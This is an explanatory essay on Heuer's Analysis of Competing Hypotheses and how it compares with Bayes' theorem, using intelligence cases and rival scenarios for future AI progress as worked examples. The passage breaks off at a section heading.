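# Analysis of Competing Hypotheses for Forecasting AI Futures

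## The method and its eight steps

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is a procedure for choosing among several explanations of a situation or forecasts of its outcome. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down its side, marks how well each item of evidence fits each hypothesis, and then prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Richards J. Heuer Jr., who spent most of his career at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), devised it for intelligence analysts working on particularly hard problems. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) divides the procedure into eight steps in a chapter titled *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, which is still the usual starting point for learning the method.

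AI forecasters face the difficulty that the method was built for. There are three competing accounts of where AI is heading. In a takeoff, AI speeds up its own development so much that progress accelerates faster than the supply of computing power. Under compute-bound growth, AI keeps improving at a pace set by the supply of computing power, not by the amount of AI research labour. In a plateau, capability growth falls well below its recent trend even though computing power keeps growing.

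Suppose someone already believes in takeoff. A new model beats last year's model on a difficult test, and a software company reports that its engineers work faster with AI. Both facts are expected under takeoff, but they are also expected under compute-bound growth. They would not be very surprising under a plateau either, since models can keep improving slowly after the trend has broken. The believer could collect such facts for years without learning which of the three accounts is right.

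### Why the first good answer is a trap

Heuer thinks most intelligence analysis relies on satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for choosing the first answer that seems good enough. The analyst picks the hypothesis that seems most likely, collects information to see whether it supports that hypothesis, and accepts the hypothesis if the fit is reasonable. If the fit is poor, the analyst either dismisses the conflicting evidence as misleading or starts again with another hypothesis. Heuer bases this description on his own experience and conversations with analysts, not on measurements.

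People with a favourite hypothesis tend to see what they are looking for and fail to record information that might have suggested a different one. An analyst considering only one hypothesis also cannot notice when the evidence for it supports others equally well.

More evidence does not necessarily make judgments more accurate. Heuer describes an experiment by Paul Slovic with eight experienced horse-race handicappers. Each picked, from a list of 88 variables, the ones he would most want to know about a horse. Each then ranked the top five horses in 40 past races, with the horses and races unidentified, using 5 variables, then 10, 20 and 40. Average accuracy stayed the same as variables were added, but all eight handicappers grew steadily more confident. Eight people is a small sample, though Heuer reports the same pattern in other fields, including in a study of 32 clinical psychologists.

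Heuer's remedy was to weigh all the hypotheses at once. Most people cannot keep three to seven hypotheses in mind while also tracking how each item of information bears on each of them, so ACH has analysts do this on paper. As a sign that weighing rival hypotheses is worth the effort, Heuer cites Frank Stech's review of intelligence successes, which found only three accounts detailed enough to show how the analysts had reasoned. All three came from the Second World War, and in all three the analysts had tested rival estimates against one another. This is weak support, because three successes cannot show how often analysts did the same thing and failed.

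### Listing the hypotheses and the evidence: steps 1 and 2

In step 1, the analyst lists the hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who have different backgrounds and perspectives. They write down every possibility, however remote, before judging any of them. Heuer insists on this because psychologists have found that people are rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and a hypothesis that is not on the list cannot be chosen. There is no correct number of hypotheses, but greater uncertainty or higher stakes call for more. If there are more than about seven, it may be better to group some together.

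Heuer's running example is the question of whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He made up the evidence and ratings to illustrate the procedure, so they don't show what Iraq intended or what American analysts knew. Pirolli, Good and colleagues (2004) reproduce the example's wording in *Evaluation of a Computer Support Tool for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. The three hypotheses are that Iraq will not retaliate (H1), that it will sponsor some minor terrorist actions (H2), and that it is planning a major terrorist attack, perhaps against one or more CIA installations (H3).

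Among hypotheses that look too improbable to consider, Heuer distinguishes unproven ones, which have no evidence for them, from disproved ones, which have positive evidence against them. The analyst may drop a disproved hypothesis but should keep an unproven one, because nobody looks for evidence about a hypothesis that is no longer on the list. Deception is the standard example of an unproven hypothesis worth keeping, since a competent deceiver leaves little evidence.

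Heuer applies the point to India's 1998 nuclear tests. The US intelligence community had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. Heuer argues that if analysts had used ACH, they would have listed the hypothesis that India was about to test and was hiding its preparations. They would then have had to ask whether American intelligence could detect those preparations despite the concealment. This kind of argument is easy to make in hindsight, but Heuer draws useful advice from the case. Anyone about to write that there is no evidence of something should first ask whether evidence would be visible if it were true.

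Step 2 is to list the significant evidence and arguments, including the analyst's own assumptions about how people, governments or organisations behave, because these often determine a judgement without anyone mentioning them. In the late 1970s many specialists on Iran assumed that an authoritarian ruler with loyal security forces would use force when threatened, and that popular agitation could not overthrow him. For months after strong signs to the contrary had built up, many still expected the Shah to survive. In ACH, assumptions like these get their own rows, where colleagues can see and dispute them.

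The invented Iraqi list has six items:

- E1: Saddam Hussein's public statement that he does not intend to retaliate
- E2: the absence of a terrorist offensive during the 1991 Gulf War
- E3: an assumption that Iraq would not want to provoke another US attack
- E4: an increase in the frequency or length of Iraqi radio broadcasts to agents
- E5: instructions to Iraqi embassies to take increased security precautions
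- E6: an assumption that failure to retaliate would mean an unacceptable loss of face for Saddam

To build such a list, the analyst takes each hypothesis in turn and asks what they should and should not see if it were true. The list should also include expected events that did not happen, such as E2.

### Across the rows: steps 3 and 4

At step 3 the analyst makes a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and fills it in one row at a time. For each item of evidence, the analyst marks whether it is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis. The marks can be pluses and minuses, letters or short notes. The analyst can also write in each cell the probability of seeing that item if that hypothesis is true, which brings the method much closer to probability theory.

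Heuer thought this step was perhaps the most important, and the one analysts are most likely to overlook or misunderstand, because it is counterintuitive. People naturally take one hypothesis and go through the evidence for it, which amounts to filling in one column of the matrix and ignoring the others. Analysts who work along each row instead have to mark how an item of evidence bears on every hypothesis, including the rivals to their favourite.

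In each row, the analyst looks for diagnosticity, or how well the item of evidence separates the hypotheses. Heuer uses the example of a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but doesn't help much in identifying which illness, because so many illnesses cause one. An item that fits every hypothesis may have no diagnostic value, however reliable or dramatic it is.

Three rows from the Iraq example differ in how well they distinguish the hypotheses. E1, Saddam's promise not to retaliate, is consistent with all three, since he might make it whether or not he planned to attack, so it does not help choose between them. E4 does help, because longer or more frequent broadcasts to agents are more likely if Iraq is planning retaliation than if it is not. E6 has a double minus under H1, which marks a very strong argument against the hypothesis that Iraq will do nothing. Heuer calls E6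 a linchpin because it pushes the conclusion towards H2 or H3, but it is an assumption about Saddam's pride, not an observation.

Heuer suggests optionally adding two scales to the cells, one for how important the item of evidence is in itself and one for how easily someone could have concealed, manipulated or faked it.

In step 4, the analyst revises the matrix. The evidence gathered so far may lead them to reword a hypothesis, add one, or merge two that no evidence can distinguish. They also add anything influencing their thinking that is not yet in the matrix, and move rows without diagnostic value, such as E1, to a separate list as a record of what was considered.

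### Down the columns: steps 5 and 6

At step 5, the analyst reads down the matrix's columns for the first time, judging one hypothesis at a time against all the evidence. The analyst looks for minuses. The hypothesis with the fewest is probably the most likely, and the one with the most is probably the least likely. Pluses count for far less, because anyone can list plenty of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. The ranking by minuses is rough, because one serious objection can matter more than several slight ones, so the analyst rechecks the evidence behind the marks before settling on an order.

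On this reading, a column full of pluses does little to support the takeoff hypothesis. Stronger support would come from a fact that fits takeoff well and both compute-bound growth and a plateau poorly.

According to Heuer, analysts who get this far often find that their judgement depends on a few items, not on the mass of information they thought was guiding them. Dstl's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a later set of notes from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, suggests how a column reading can come out. It turns Heuer's Iraqi matrix into a formal map of arguments in which every minus is an objection and a double minus counts the same as a single one. H2, the minor attacks, survived on every reading of the map, while H1 and H3 survived on only some. Dstl also questions the word "competing", because Heuer's analyst seems to assess the hypotheses side by side and more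 or less independently. It leaves open whether making them contradict one another outright would add anything.

Step 6 tests how much the conclusion depends on those few decisive items. The analyst supposes that each is wrong, misleading or open to another interpretation, and works out what would then change. Checking the items may mean reading original documents instead of trusting someone else's summary, or asking whether an adversary knew about a source and could have fed it misleading information. In the Iraqi example, the obvious item to test is E6. If Saddam could have borne the loss of face, the strongest argument against H1, "Iraq will not retaliate", disappears and the hypothesis becomes plausible again.

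### Reporting and watching: steps 7 and 8

At step 7, the analyst should report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, not just the leading one, because someone acting on the report may need a fallback plan for the second or third possibility. Heuer adds that a phrase like "probably true" could mean anything from a 55 to an 85 per cent chance, which leaves a 15 to 45 per cent chance that the judgement is wrong, and he urges analysts to be more specific. He admits that the narrative essay, the usual form of an intelligence report, suits this badly. Discussing alternatives makes the essay longer, many analysts feel that it weakens the argument, and some fear that a reader will favour a rejected hypothesis.

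Step 8 is to name milestones, which are future observations that would change the ranking of the hypotheses. Milestones help readers who follow a question over months or years. They also make it harder for analysts to explain away evidence that they said in advance would change their minds. This may be the most useful step for AI, since new evidence arrives every month and each camp is practised at fitting it to its existing views.

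### What the procedure promises

Heuer called ACH a proven and surprisingly effective process that improves the odds of a right answer. But the chapter contains no test of ACH, and the research it cites is about how people think up hypotheses. Heuer also acknowledges that ACH guarantees an appropriate process but, like any other procedure, can't guarantee a correct answer, because the result still depends on fallible judgement applied to incomplete and ambiguous information.

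Heuer tells analysts, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." If they disagree with the result, he says, they must have left out an important factor and should go back and add it. This advice is sensible, but it lets an analyst attached to a hypothesis keep adding rows until the matrix favors it. The safeguard is that colleagues can read the rows, and those who reach a different conclusion can find the cell on which they differ and argue about it.

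Heuer also expected that people who use ACH would often become less sure of what they thought they knew, because the alternatives would look likelier than before. He considered this greater uncertainty accurate for situations with little data and many possibilities. He thought that with practice, analysts could absorb the basic ideas and save the full eight steps for highly controversial questions.

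### From the CIA to classrooms and software

ACH began as an optional technique, but that changed after the attacks of September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, which both led to reviews of what American intelligence had got wrong. In the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, Congress told the new Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies conduct "alternative analysis" where appropriate, and to put someone in charge of checking that finished reports meet standards of "proper analytic tradecraft". The Act's sections on analysis mention neither ACH nor structured techniques by name, although some later accounts say the Act made structured techniques compulsory. The agencies turned the general duty into particular methods.

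They did so largely through training. In 2008 the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote a primer for its own courses. The 2009 government edition of the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* describes ACH as highly effective when there is a large amount of data to absorb, but cites no study to support this. Britain's Ministry of Defence put the method in a handbook for its analysts in 2013. By then ACH was perhaps the best known of all the structured techniques, according to the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), a review by a committee of US behavioural and social scientists. The committee also wanted every such technique judged by how it performs in conditions close to those that analysts face. Heuer's book still attracts interest, and *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article on the CIA's website, makes him a main target, criticising him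 for reducing analysis to psychology and neglecting errors of logic.

Researchers at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) turned the method into a program called ACH0. The analyst enters hypotheses and evidence in a table and marks each cell on a scale from very consistent to very inconsistent. Each item of evidence gets a weight of high, medium or low. The program computes a score for each hypothesis from the inconsistent marks alone. It can sort the evidence by diagnosticity, type of source or date, so the analyst can check, for instance, whether the ranking of hypotheses changes when only recent evidence counts.

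Pirolli and colleagues tested ACH0 with 25 students in an intelligence class at the Naval Postgraduate School. Twelve used the program and thirteen used ACH with paper and rulers, all on the same two cases. The groups did not differ significantly in how many hypotheses they considered, how much evidence they listed or what share of their cells they marked inconsistent. The paper group did report a heavier workload, 5.1 on a seven-point scale against 3.9 for the program group. Because everyone used ACH, the trial could not show whether the method improves on ordinary judgement. Pirolli and colleagues acknowledged, among other limits, that the program cannot supply accurate probabilities and does not help with many of the mental steps in analysis.

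Despite all this use in intelligence work, there seems to be no published ACH matrix comparing scenarios for AI progress. An obscure one could easily have gone unnoticed, and an agency may have made one privately.

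## Consistency, diagnosticity and Bayes' theorem

Heuer's eight steps do not define what it means for evidence to be "consistent" with a hypothesis such as AI takeoff. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, note that an analyst might take consistency to mean how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, how probable the hypothesis is now that the evidence is in, or a feeling that the two match. Analysts who agree on every fact could therefore mark the same cell of the matrix differently, and a single analyst could switch meanings between rows.

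### Three meanings of "consistent"

The likelihood is the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, and the posterior probability is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The two can differ widely, as Heuer shows in *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, another chapter of his 1999 book. In his example, set during the Vietnam War, a fighter attacks an American reconnaissance plane at twilight, and the American pilot identifies it as Cambodian. In tests, he identifies fighters correctly 80 per cent of the time. Of the jets in the area, 85 per cent are Vietnamese and 15 per cent are Cambodian.

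In 100 such encounters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian jets and would mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese jets for Cambodian ones. That makes 29 reports of a Cambodian jet, of which 12 are right. So the likelihood of the report if the jet was Cambodian is 80 per cent, but the probability that the jet was Cambodian given the report is only 41 per cent. An analyst who takes "consistent" to mean likelihood would put a strong plus under "Cambodian", while one who takes it to mean posterior probability would notice that the jet was probably Vietnamese and might put a minus in the same cell.

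Resemblance can mislead analysts even when they don't confuse the two probabilities. If an AI company announced that its AI agents had run experiments all weekend while the staff were away, the announcement might be just as likely under takeoff as under compute-bound growth, where AI does plenty of research labour but chips still limit the pace. An analyst going by feel would still mark it highly consistent with takeoff, because it sounds like one. Psychologists call judging probability by resemblance the representativeness heuristic, and Karvetski and Mandel link it to several known biases.

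Heuer probably had something close to likelihood in mind. The numbers *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* lets analysts put in the cells are likelihoods, and his reading of the Iraqi radio broadcasts also fits that meaning. E6, the assumption about Saddam's loss of face, fits it less well. It is odd to ask how probable that assumption would be if Iraq were not going to retaliate. The double minus under "Iraq will not retaliate" more naturally means that inaction is very improbable if the assumption holds, which is a posterior probability.

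### Bayes' theorem for rival hypotheses

Bayes' theorem is the rule of probability theory that leads from likelihoods to posterior probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* says people should assess hypotheses by these likelihoods, meaning how likely each hypothesis makes the evidence. The CIA took an interest in the theorem long before Heuer's book came out. The agency's *Theorem for Prediction* reports that its Office of Current Intelligence used the theorem in the summer of 1967 to design a mathematical simulation of predictive analysis in recent crises.

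For two hypotheses, H1 and H2, and an item of evidence E, the theorem in odds form is:

P(H1 given E) / P(H2 given E) = P(H1) / P(H2) × P(E given H1) / P(E given H2)

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which compare the two hypotheses before the analyst considers E. The second is the likelihood ratio, the likelihood of E under H1 divided by its likelihood under H2. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds. For the jet, the prior odds of Cambodian to Vietnamese are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, or 4. The posterior odds are therefore 60 to 85, which gives a probability of 12/29, or about 41%, that the jet is Cambodian.

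When there are several items of evidence, the posterior odds after one become the prior odds for the next. Karvetski and Mandel give an example in which a graffiti suspect is either a street artist or a gang member. A background check gives a 75 per cent probability that he is a street artist, so the odds start at 3 to 1. An informant who is right 55 per cent of the time then says he is a street artist. The likelihood ratio is 55 to 45, which raises the odds to about 3.7 to 1. A second informant, who is right 95 per cent of the time, says he is a gang member, a likelihood ratio of 19 to 1 in favour of that hypothesis. The probability that he is a gang member is now about 84 per cent, although two of the three items point to street artist.

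With three or more hypotheses, the analyst multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides each product by the sum of all the products. For example, with invented priors of 25 per cent for takeoff, 50 per cent for compute-bound growth and 25 per cent for a plateau, and an item of evidence with likelihoods of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the products are 15, 15 and 2.5 per cent. The posteriors are therefore about 46, 46 and 8 per cent.

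### Why a hypothesis needs rivals

Abram Demski (2018), in *Bayes' Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, argues from that last division that anyone who accepts the theorem will almost inevitably end up with something like Heuer's method. Nobody can test a hypothesis on its own, though the usual way of writing the theorem obscures this. The denominator, P(E), is the overall probability of the evidence, which is a sum over all the hypotheses and can't be calculated without listing them. Lumping the alternatives together as "not H" doesn't avoid the problem, because "not H" has no likelihood until someone decides which rivals it covers and how probable each is.

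In the invented AI example, the evidence favours takeoff over a plateau by 6 to 1, but over compute-bound growth by only 2 to 1. Against both rivals together, weighted by their priors, the ratio is about 2.6 to 1. A believer in takeoff who tested it only against a plateau would think the evidence three times as strong as it is against compute-bound growth. Demski therefore wants people to compare a hypothesis with the strongest alternatives they can think of, not with a convenient default. He also finds this more precise than advising people to try hard to falsify their own hypothesis, since it is often unclear how to do that without a good rival.

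A commenter on Demski's essay objected that the most important hypotheses are sometimes ones nobody can state yet, so a list may need a default entry for them. Demski agreed that it was hard to see how one entry could represent everything left out. He suggested that people could learn from experience how overconfident their explicit lists tend to make them, and correct for it. That would be hard to learn for AI scenarios, because there are few past cases.

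Demski thinks Heuer's chart is better than nothing but has several complaints about it. When he tried an invented matrix about a suspected data breach, he had to add the hypothesis "no data breach" before he could judge the evidence for a breach, which turned out to be weaker than it had seemed. He also saw how misleading rough pluses and minuses can be. He worries that the chart makes compatibility look symmetrical, so an analyst may not realise that each cell should hold the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, not the reverse.

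Another criticism in the comments was that this last worry is not too serious, because likelihood is closer to what people ordinarily mean by "compatible". Heuer's pilot example partly supports this, since he says people commonly answer a question about the posterior with 80 per cent, which is the likelihood. Analysts may therefore be less likely to go wrong when filling in the cells than when reading a finished column of likelihoods as the probability of the hypothesis.

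### What makes a row diagnostic

If the cells hold likelihoods, diagnosticity can be defined exactly as the spread of the likelihoods across a row, measured by the ratios between them. When the likelihoods are all equal, every ratio is 1 and the probabilities of the hypotheses don't change. For example, if a chatbot's novel won a major literary prize, and the chance of this was 1 per cent under each of takeoff, compute-bound growth and a plateau, the news would be surprising, but a forecaster who began with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 per cent should keep them.

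The strength of evidence depends on the ratio between its likelihoods under two hypotheses, not the difference between them. Likelihoods of 10 and 1 per cent differ by nine points, as do likelihoods of 99 and 90 per cent, but the first ratio is 10 to 1 and the second only 1.1 to 1. If an event with likelihoods of 99 and 90 per cent doesn't happen, its absence is strong evidence, because the likelihoods of that absence are 1 and 10 per cent.

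*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) contains a milder case of this. Analysts try to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belongs to, knowing how common each of twelve traits is in each tribe. High socio-economic status occurs in 75 per cent of the Acanda and Bango and in 90 per cent of the Conda and Dengo. If the man had it, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2 to 1 in favour of the Conda or Dengo. He does not, and since 25 per cent of the Acanda and Bango lack it against 10 per cent of the others, the ratio is 2.5 to 1 in favour of the Acanda or Bango. This supports Heuer's advice to list expected things that did not happen. The trait does not help analysts decide between the Acanda and the Bango, because it is equally common in both.

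Coarse consistency marks can hide differences in likelihood. An item with a likelihood of 90 per cent under one hypothesis and 60 per cent under another would probably be marked "consistent" with both, and the analyst would remove it at step 4 as having no diagnostic value. But its likelihood ratio is 1.5, and ten independent items like it would shift even odds to about 58 to 1.

### Where the inconsistency score and Bayes' theorem disagree

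An analyst rates five items of evidence on a scale from -2, highly inconsistent, to +2, highly consistent. Hypothesis A gets {2, 2, 2, 2, -2} and hypothesis B gets {0, 0, 1, 0, -1}. The inconsistency score adds up only the negative ratings, so A scores -2 and B scores -1. ACH ranks B first because the evidence against it is weaker.

To compare this with Bayes' theorem, the ratings need a meaning in terms of likelihood. Let each point stand for a doubling, so that an item rated +2 is four times as likely as one rated 0 in the same row, and an item rated -2 is a quarter as likely. If a rating of 0 means a likelihood of 20 per cent, the matrix becomes:

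| Item | Rating of A | Rating of B | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | Likelihood ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| 2 | +2 | 0 | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| 3 | +2 | +1 | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| 4 | +2 | 0 | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| 5 | -2 | -1 | 5% | 10% | 1/2 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 64. The rating totals, +6 for A and 0 for B, give the same figure, because six doublings make 64. The 20 per cent cancels out of every ratio, so its value does not matter. If A and B have equal priors, A has a probability of about 98 per cent, even though it ranks second under ACH.

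The doubling is an assumption, and Heuer assigned no such value to his marks. Someone defending the ACH ranking could say that "highly inconsistent" should mean much less than a quarter as likely. The first four items favour A by 128 to 1, so the evidence as a whole would favour B if the fifth item were more than 128 times as likely under B as under A. That could happen if A made the fifth item almost impossible, and the argument for ignoring favourable evidence relies on refutations of this kind. With ordinary evidence that is only moderately inconsistent with A, the ACH ranking is wrong.

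### When the two methods agree

The inconsistency score and Bayes' theorem always give the same ranking if the following conditions hold:

- The hypotheses have equal priors.
- The items of evidence are independent of one another within each hypothesis.
- A rating of -1 cuts the likelihood by the same factor in every row, and a rating of -2 cuts it by that factor twice.
- All ratings of 0 or above in a row stand for the same likelihood, so the pluses carry no information about which hypothesis is right.

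For example, suppose a rating of 0 or above means a likelihood of 80 per cent, -1 means 40 per cent and -2 means 20 per cent. A hypothesis with ratings of +1, +1 and -1 has a combined likelihood of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.256. A rival with +1, -2 and -1 has 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.064. Their inconsistency scores, -1 and -3, differ by two points, and their likelihoods differ by two doublings, a ratio of 4 to 1.

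The rankings can also agree when some of these conditions fail. If the items are independent and each point is a doubling, the rankings agree on two hypotheses whenever one's lead on minuses exceeds its rival's advantage from pluses and priors. In the example of A and B, B leads by one point on minuses, but A leads by seven on pluses.

Adding marks is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods only if each step on the scale multiplies the likelihood by the same amount, and this condition is easy to break. Dhami and colleagues describe how the British Ministry of Defence's 2013 handbook departs from ACH. Analysts following it judge how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, score that likelihood from 0 (less than 10 per cent) to 4 (more than 75 per cent), and add up the scores. They are using likelihoods, as Heuer suggested, but adding these scores is a mistake because the scale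 breaks the condition.

Suppose one item of evidence has a likelihood of 95 per cent under a hypothesis and another has a likelihood of 1 per cent, while both have a likelihood of 20 per cent under a rival. The handbook's system scores the first hypothesis 4 + 0 = 4 and the rival 1 + 1 = 2, so it favours the first. Multiplying the likelihoods gives 0.95 per cent for the first and 4 per cent for the rival, so with equal priors the rival is about four times as probable. The handbook's system favours the wrong hypothesis here because an almost impossible item can lower a hypothesis's total by at most four points, which likely items can make up for.

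### No place for priors

The plain matrix does not include priors. If the pilot's report were the only row, "Cambodian" would have a plus and "Vietnamese" a minus, so ACH would rank "Cambodian" first, even though the probability that the jet was Vietnamese was 59 per cent.

The tribes puzzle shows the same gap on a larger scale. The Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo make up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. The table below compares two results from Bayes' theorem. The first gives every tribe the same prior, and the second, from Dhami and colleagues, uses the population shares as priors. Both treat the twelve traits as independent within each tribe.

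| Tribe | Share of population | Posterior with equal priors | Posterior with population shares as priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

The traits alone slightly favour the Acanda. But only one person in twenty is Acanda, so that tribe drops from first place to last once population shares are included. The inconsistency scores would not show either effect, because all four tribes score -7 if the analyst gives a trait -2 where its likelihood is 10 per cent, -1 where it is 25 per cent and no minus where it is higher.

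Dhami and colleagues conclude that ACH will diverge from Bayes' theorem when the priors are far from equal. People often neglect base rates already, so a method that leaves them out is unlikely to help. Demski addressed this by treating the prior as another item of evidence. On the doubling scale, prior odds of 8 to 1 against a hypothesis are worth three points, so the analyst could add a row with -3 in that hypothesis's column. Some of the assumptions that analysts list at step 2 are effectively base rates, but an analyst could still complete all eight steps without thinking about priors.

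There is no census from which to take priors for AI scenarios. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, a forum post on reasoning about AI, suggests using likelihood ratios alone and leaving the priors aside. A matrix built this way would show how far the evidence should shift a reader's beliefs, whatever they were beforehand, but not which scenario is most probable, which ACH is meant to identify.

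### One fact, two rows

The plain matrix also adds up its rows as if the items of evidence were independent. Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the items are independent within each hypothesis, meaning that if the hypothesis is true, learning one item does not change the probability of another. The items need not be independent overall. For example, if a coin may be bent, each head makes the next head more likely, but only because it is evidence about the bend, so the tosses are independent once the bend is known.

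Suppose an anonymous engineer tells a newspaper that AI has doubled her laboratory's pace of research. If such a story is four times as likely under takeoff as under compute-bound growth, a forecaster who began with even odds between the two should now give takeoff 80 per cent. Then a second newspaper reprints the story. Once the first story was out, the reprint was about equally likely under both hypotheses, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 and the probability of takeoff should stay at about 80 per cent. If the forecaster gave the reprint its own row and scored it like the original, the odds would wrongly rise to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent.

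The inconsistency score has the same flaw. If the story gives compute-bound growth a score of -2, counting the reprint as well lowers it to -4, which would rank it behind a plateau with a score of -3.

Most duplicate evidence is harder to spot than a reprint. The forum post gives the example of a medical test that misses a patient's illness. A second test of the same kind is likely to miss it too, so a repeat is worth less than a different type of test. In the post's AI example, someone whose theory made GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, look improbable should count GPT-4 against that theory. They should not mark the theory down again each time a paper presents another way to steer such models. If training on human feedback works on GPT-4, then under almost any theory cheaper forms of fine-tuning should work on it as well.

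Karvetski and Mandel point out that ACH has no rule for dividing evidence into rows or for handling items that overlap. They report that in an earlier experiment with Daniel Irwin, ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. A new AI model that beats its predecessor on ten benchmarks could take up one row or ten, and an analyst who wants the result to count for more has a reason to choose ten. Bayesian networks handle overlap formally by recording how items of evidence depend on one another. An analyst with only pen and paper can ask how probable each new row is given both the hypothesis and all the rows above it. After the first few benchmarks, the rest would probably have likelihood ratios close to 1, and the analyst could merge them into a single row.

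## Why the method counts only evidence against a hypothesis

In the example of hypotheses A and B, ACH ranked A second even though the evidence as a whole made it far more probable, because the inconsistency score left out four items in A's favour. Heuer left such items out on purpose. His argument in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Favourable evidence usually fits several hypotheses, so no amount of it proves any one of them.
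2. A single contrary item can be enough to reject a hypothesis.
3. People naturally give favourable evidence too much weight and contrary evidence too little.
4. Analysts should therefore rank hypotheses by the evidence against them.

Heuer offers this as practical advice. He says the scientific method "obviously cannot be applied in toto to intuitive judgment", and takes from it only the habit of trying to disprove hypotheses. His later co-author Randolph Pherson went further and described ACH as the application of Karl Popper's philosophy of science to intelligence (quoted in Niemoczynski 2025, *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*).

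### Evidence that fits several hypotheses

Heuer illustrates the first premise with the warning signs that intelligence agencies watch for before an attack. Many of these signs also fit the hypothesis that a government is moving troops as a bluff, to exert diplomatic pressure.

This is right, but evidence against a hypothesis can also fail to distinguish it from others. If a year passed without any company releasing a better AI model, that would count against both takeoff and compute-bound growth, and might not help a forecaster choose between them.

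By step 5, the analyst has removed the rows that do not separate the hypotheses. Any remaining plus is in a row that does separate them, so the first premise is no reason to ignore it.

### Swans and single events

The second premise resembles Popper's point about universal claims. "All swans are white" covers every swan, past, present and future, so no number of white swans can prove it, but one black swan refutes it. The refutation is a valid deduction, because if a theory implies that we will observe something and we don't, the theory is false. Inferring that a theory is true because we observe what it implies is a fallacy. Rain makes the pavement wet, but a wet pavement does not prove that it rained, because someone may have used a hose.

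David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, and several colleagues object that intelligence hypotheses are rarely universal. "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon" is about one country at one time, and hardly any single observation would rule it out. For some forecasts, Popper's asymmetry is reversed. One explosion would prove the forecast that India will test a nuclear weapon this year, but no single day without a test would refute it. Likewise, a forecast that AI will speed up its own development by 2030 could visibly come true, but one disappointing model would not refute it.

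Heuer had seen part of this problem. Earlier in his book he concedes that evidence usually only makes a hypothesis more or less likely, so analysts can seldom eliminate one entirely. He says this weakens the conclusions they can draw by trying to eliminate hypotheses, but does not justify trying to confirm them instead.

Even in science, a prediction may fail because of a measurement error or a false side assumption rather than a fault in the theory. According to *Dr. Popper* (2019), an essay on the blog Uneasy Money, Popper accepted this but replied that he was describing how scientists ought to behave, and that they should not protect a theory by inventing special assumptions whenever a prediction fails. That is good advice for forecasters too, but it gives them no way to judge how much a contrary report should change their minds.

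A report that seems to refute a hypothesis can be strong but inconclusive evidence against it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a hypothesis rules out an event, while its rival gives the event a 50 per cent chance. A newspaper then reports that the event has happened. Such a report appears 95 per cent of the time when the event is real and 5 per cent of the time when it is not. The report therefore has a 5 per cent chance of appearing under the hypothesis and a 50 per cent chance under the rival, a ratio of 10 to 1 in the rival's favour. Its effect depends on the prior. Someone who began with even odds should now give the hypothesis about 9 per cent, while someone who began at 95 per cent should still give it about 66 per cent.

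### When there is no evidence

Missing evidence makes the second premise even harder to apply, because an analyst has to decide whether the absence counts against a hypothesis. Heuer's distinction between unproven and disproved hypotheses matters here. When an expected sign does not appear, he tells analysts to ask why. The event may not have happened, it may not normally be observable, someone may be concealing it, or nobody may have looked.

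Heuer asked whether analysts could have expected to see any sign of India's hidden preparations for its 1998 nuclear tests. To answer, they would have had to judge India's motive, opportunity and means to hide the work. The motive was clear, because open preparations would have brought international pressure to stop.

We can answer Heuer's question by calculating likelihoods. Suppose, again with invented figures, that American intelligence would detect open preparations 90 per cent of the time and hidden ones 20 per cent of the time, and that it never raises a false alarm. The probability of seeing nothing is 10 per cent if India is preparing openly, 80 per cent if it is hiding its preparations, and 100 per cent if it has no plans to test.

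| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of seeing nothing | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test planned | 70% | 100% | 84% |
| Open preparations | 15% | 10% | 2% |
| Hidden preparations | 15% | 80% | 14% |

Seeing no sign of preparations nearly disproves open ones but leaves hidden ones almost as probable as before. In Heuer's terms, the hidden ones are unproven. An outsider who sees no sign of takeoff inside an AI company likewise has to estimate how visible a takeoff would be.

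Heuer's advice to keep unproven hypotheses could leave analysts suspecting deception forever, but he allows them to drop the suspicion after a systematic search finds nothing. On the figures above, ten independent searches would all miss hidden preparations only about 11 per cent of the time, so finding nothing in all ten would be fairly strong evidence that there were none. But real searches are seldom independent, because a trick that hides preparations from one satellite pass will probably hide them from the next.

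### How people treat favourable evidence

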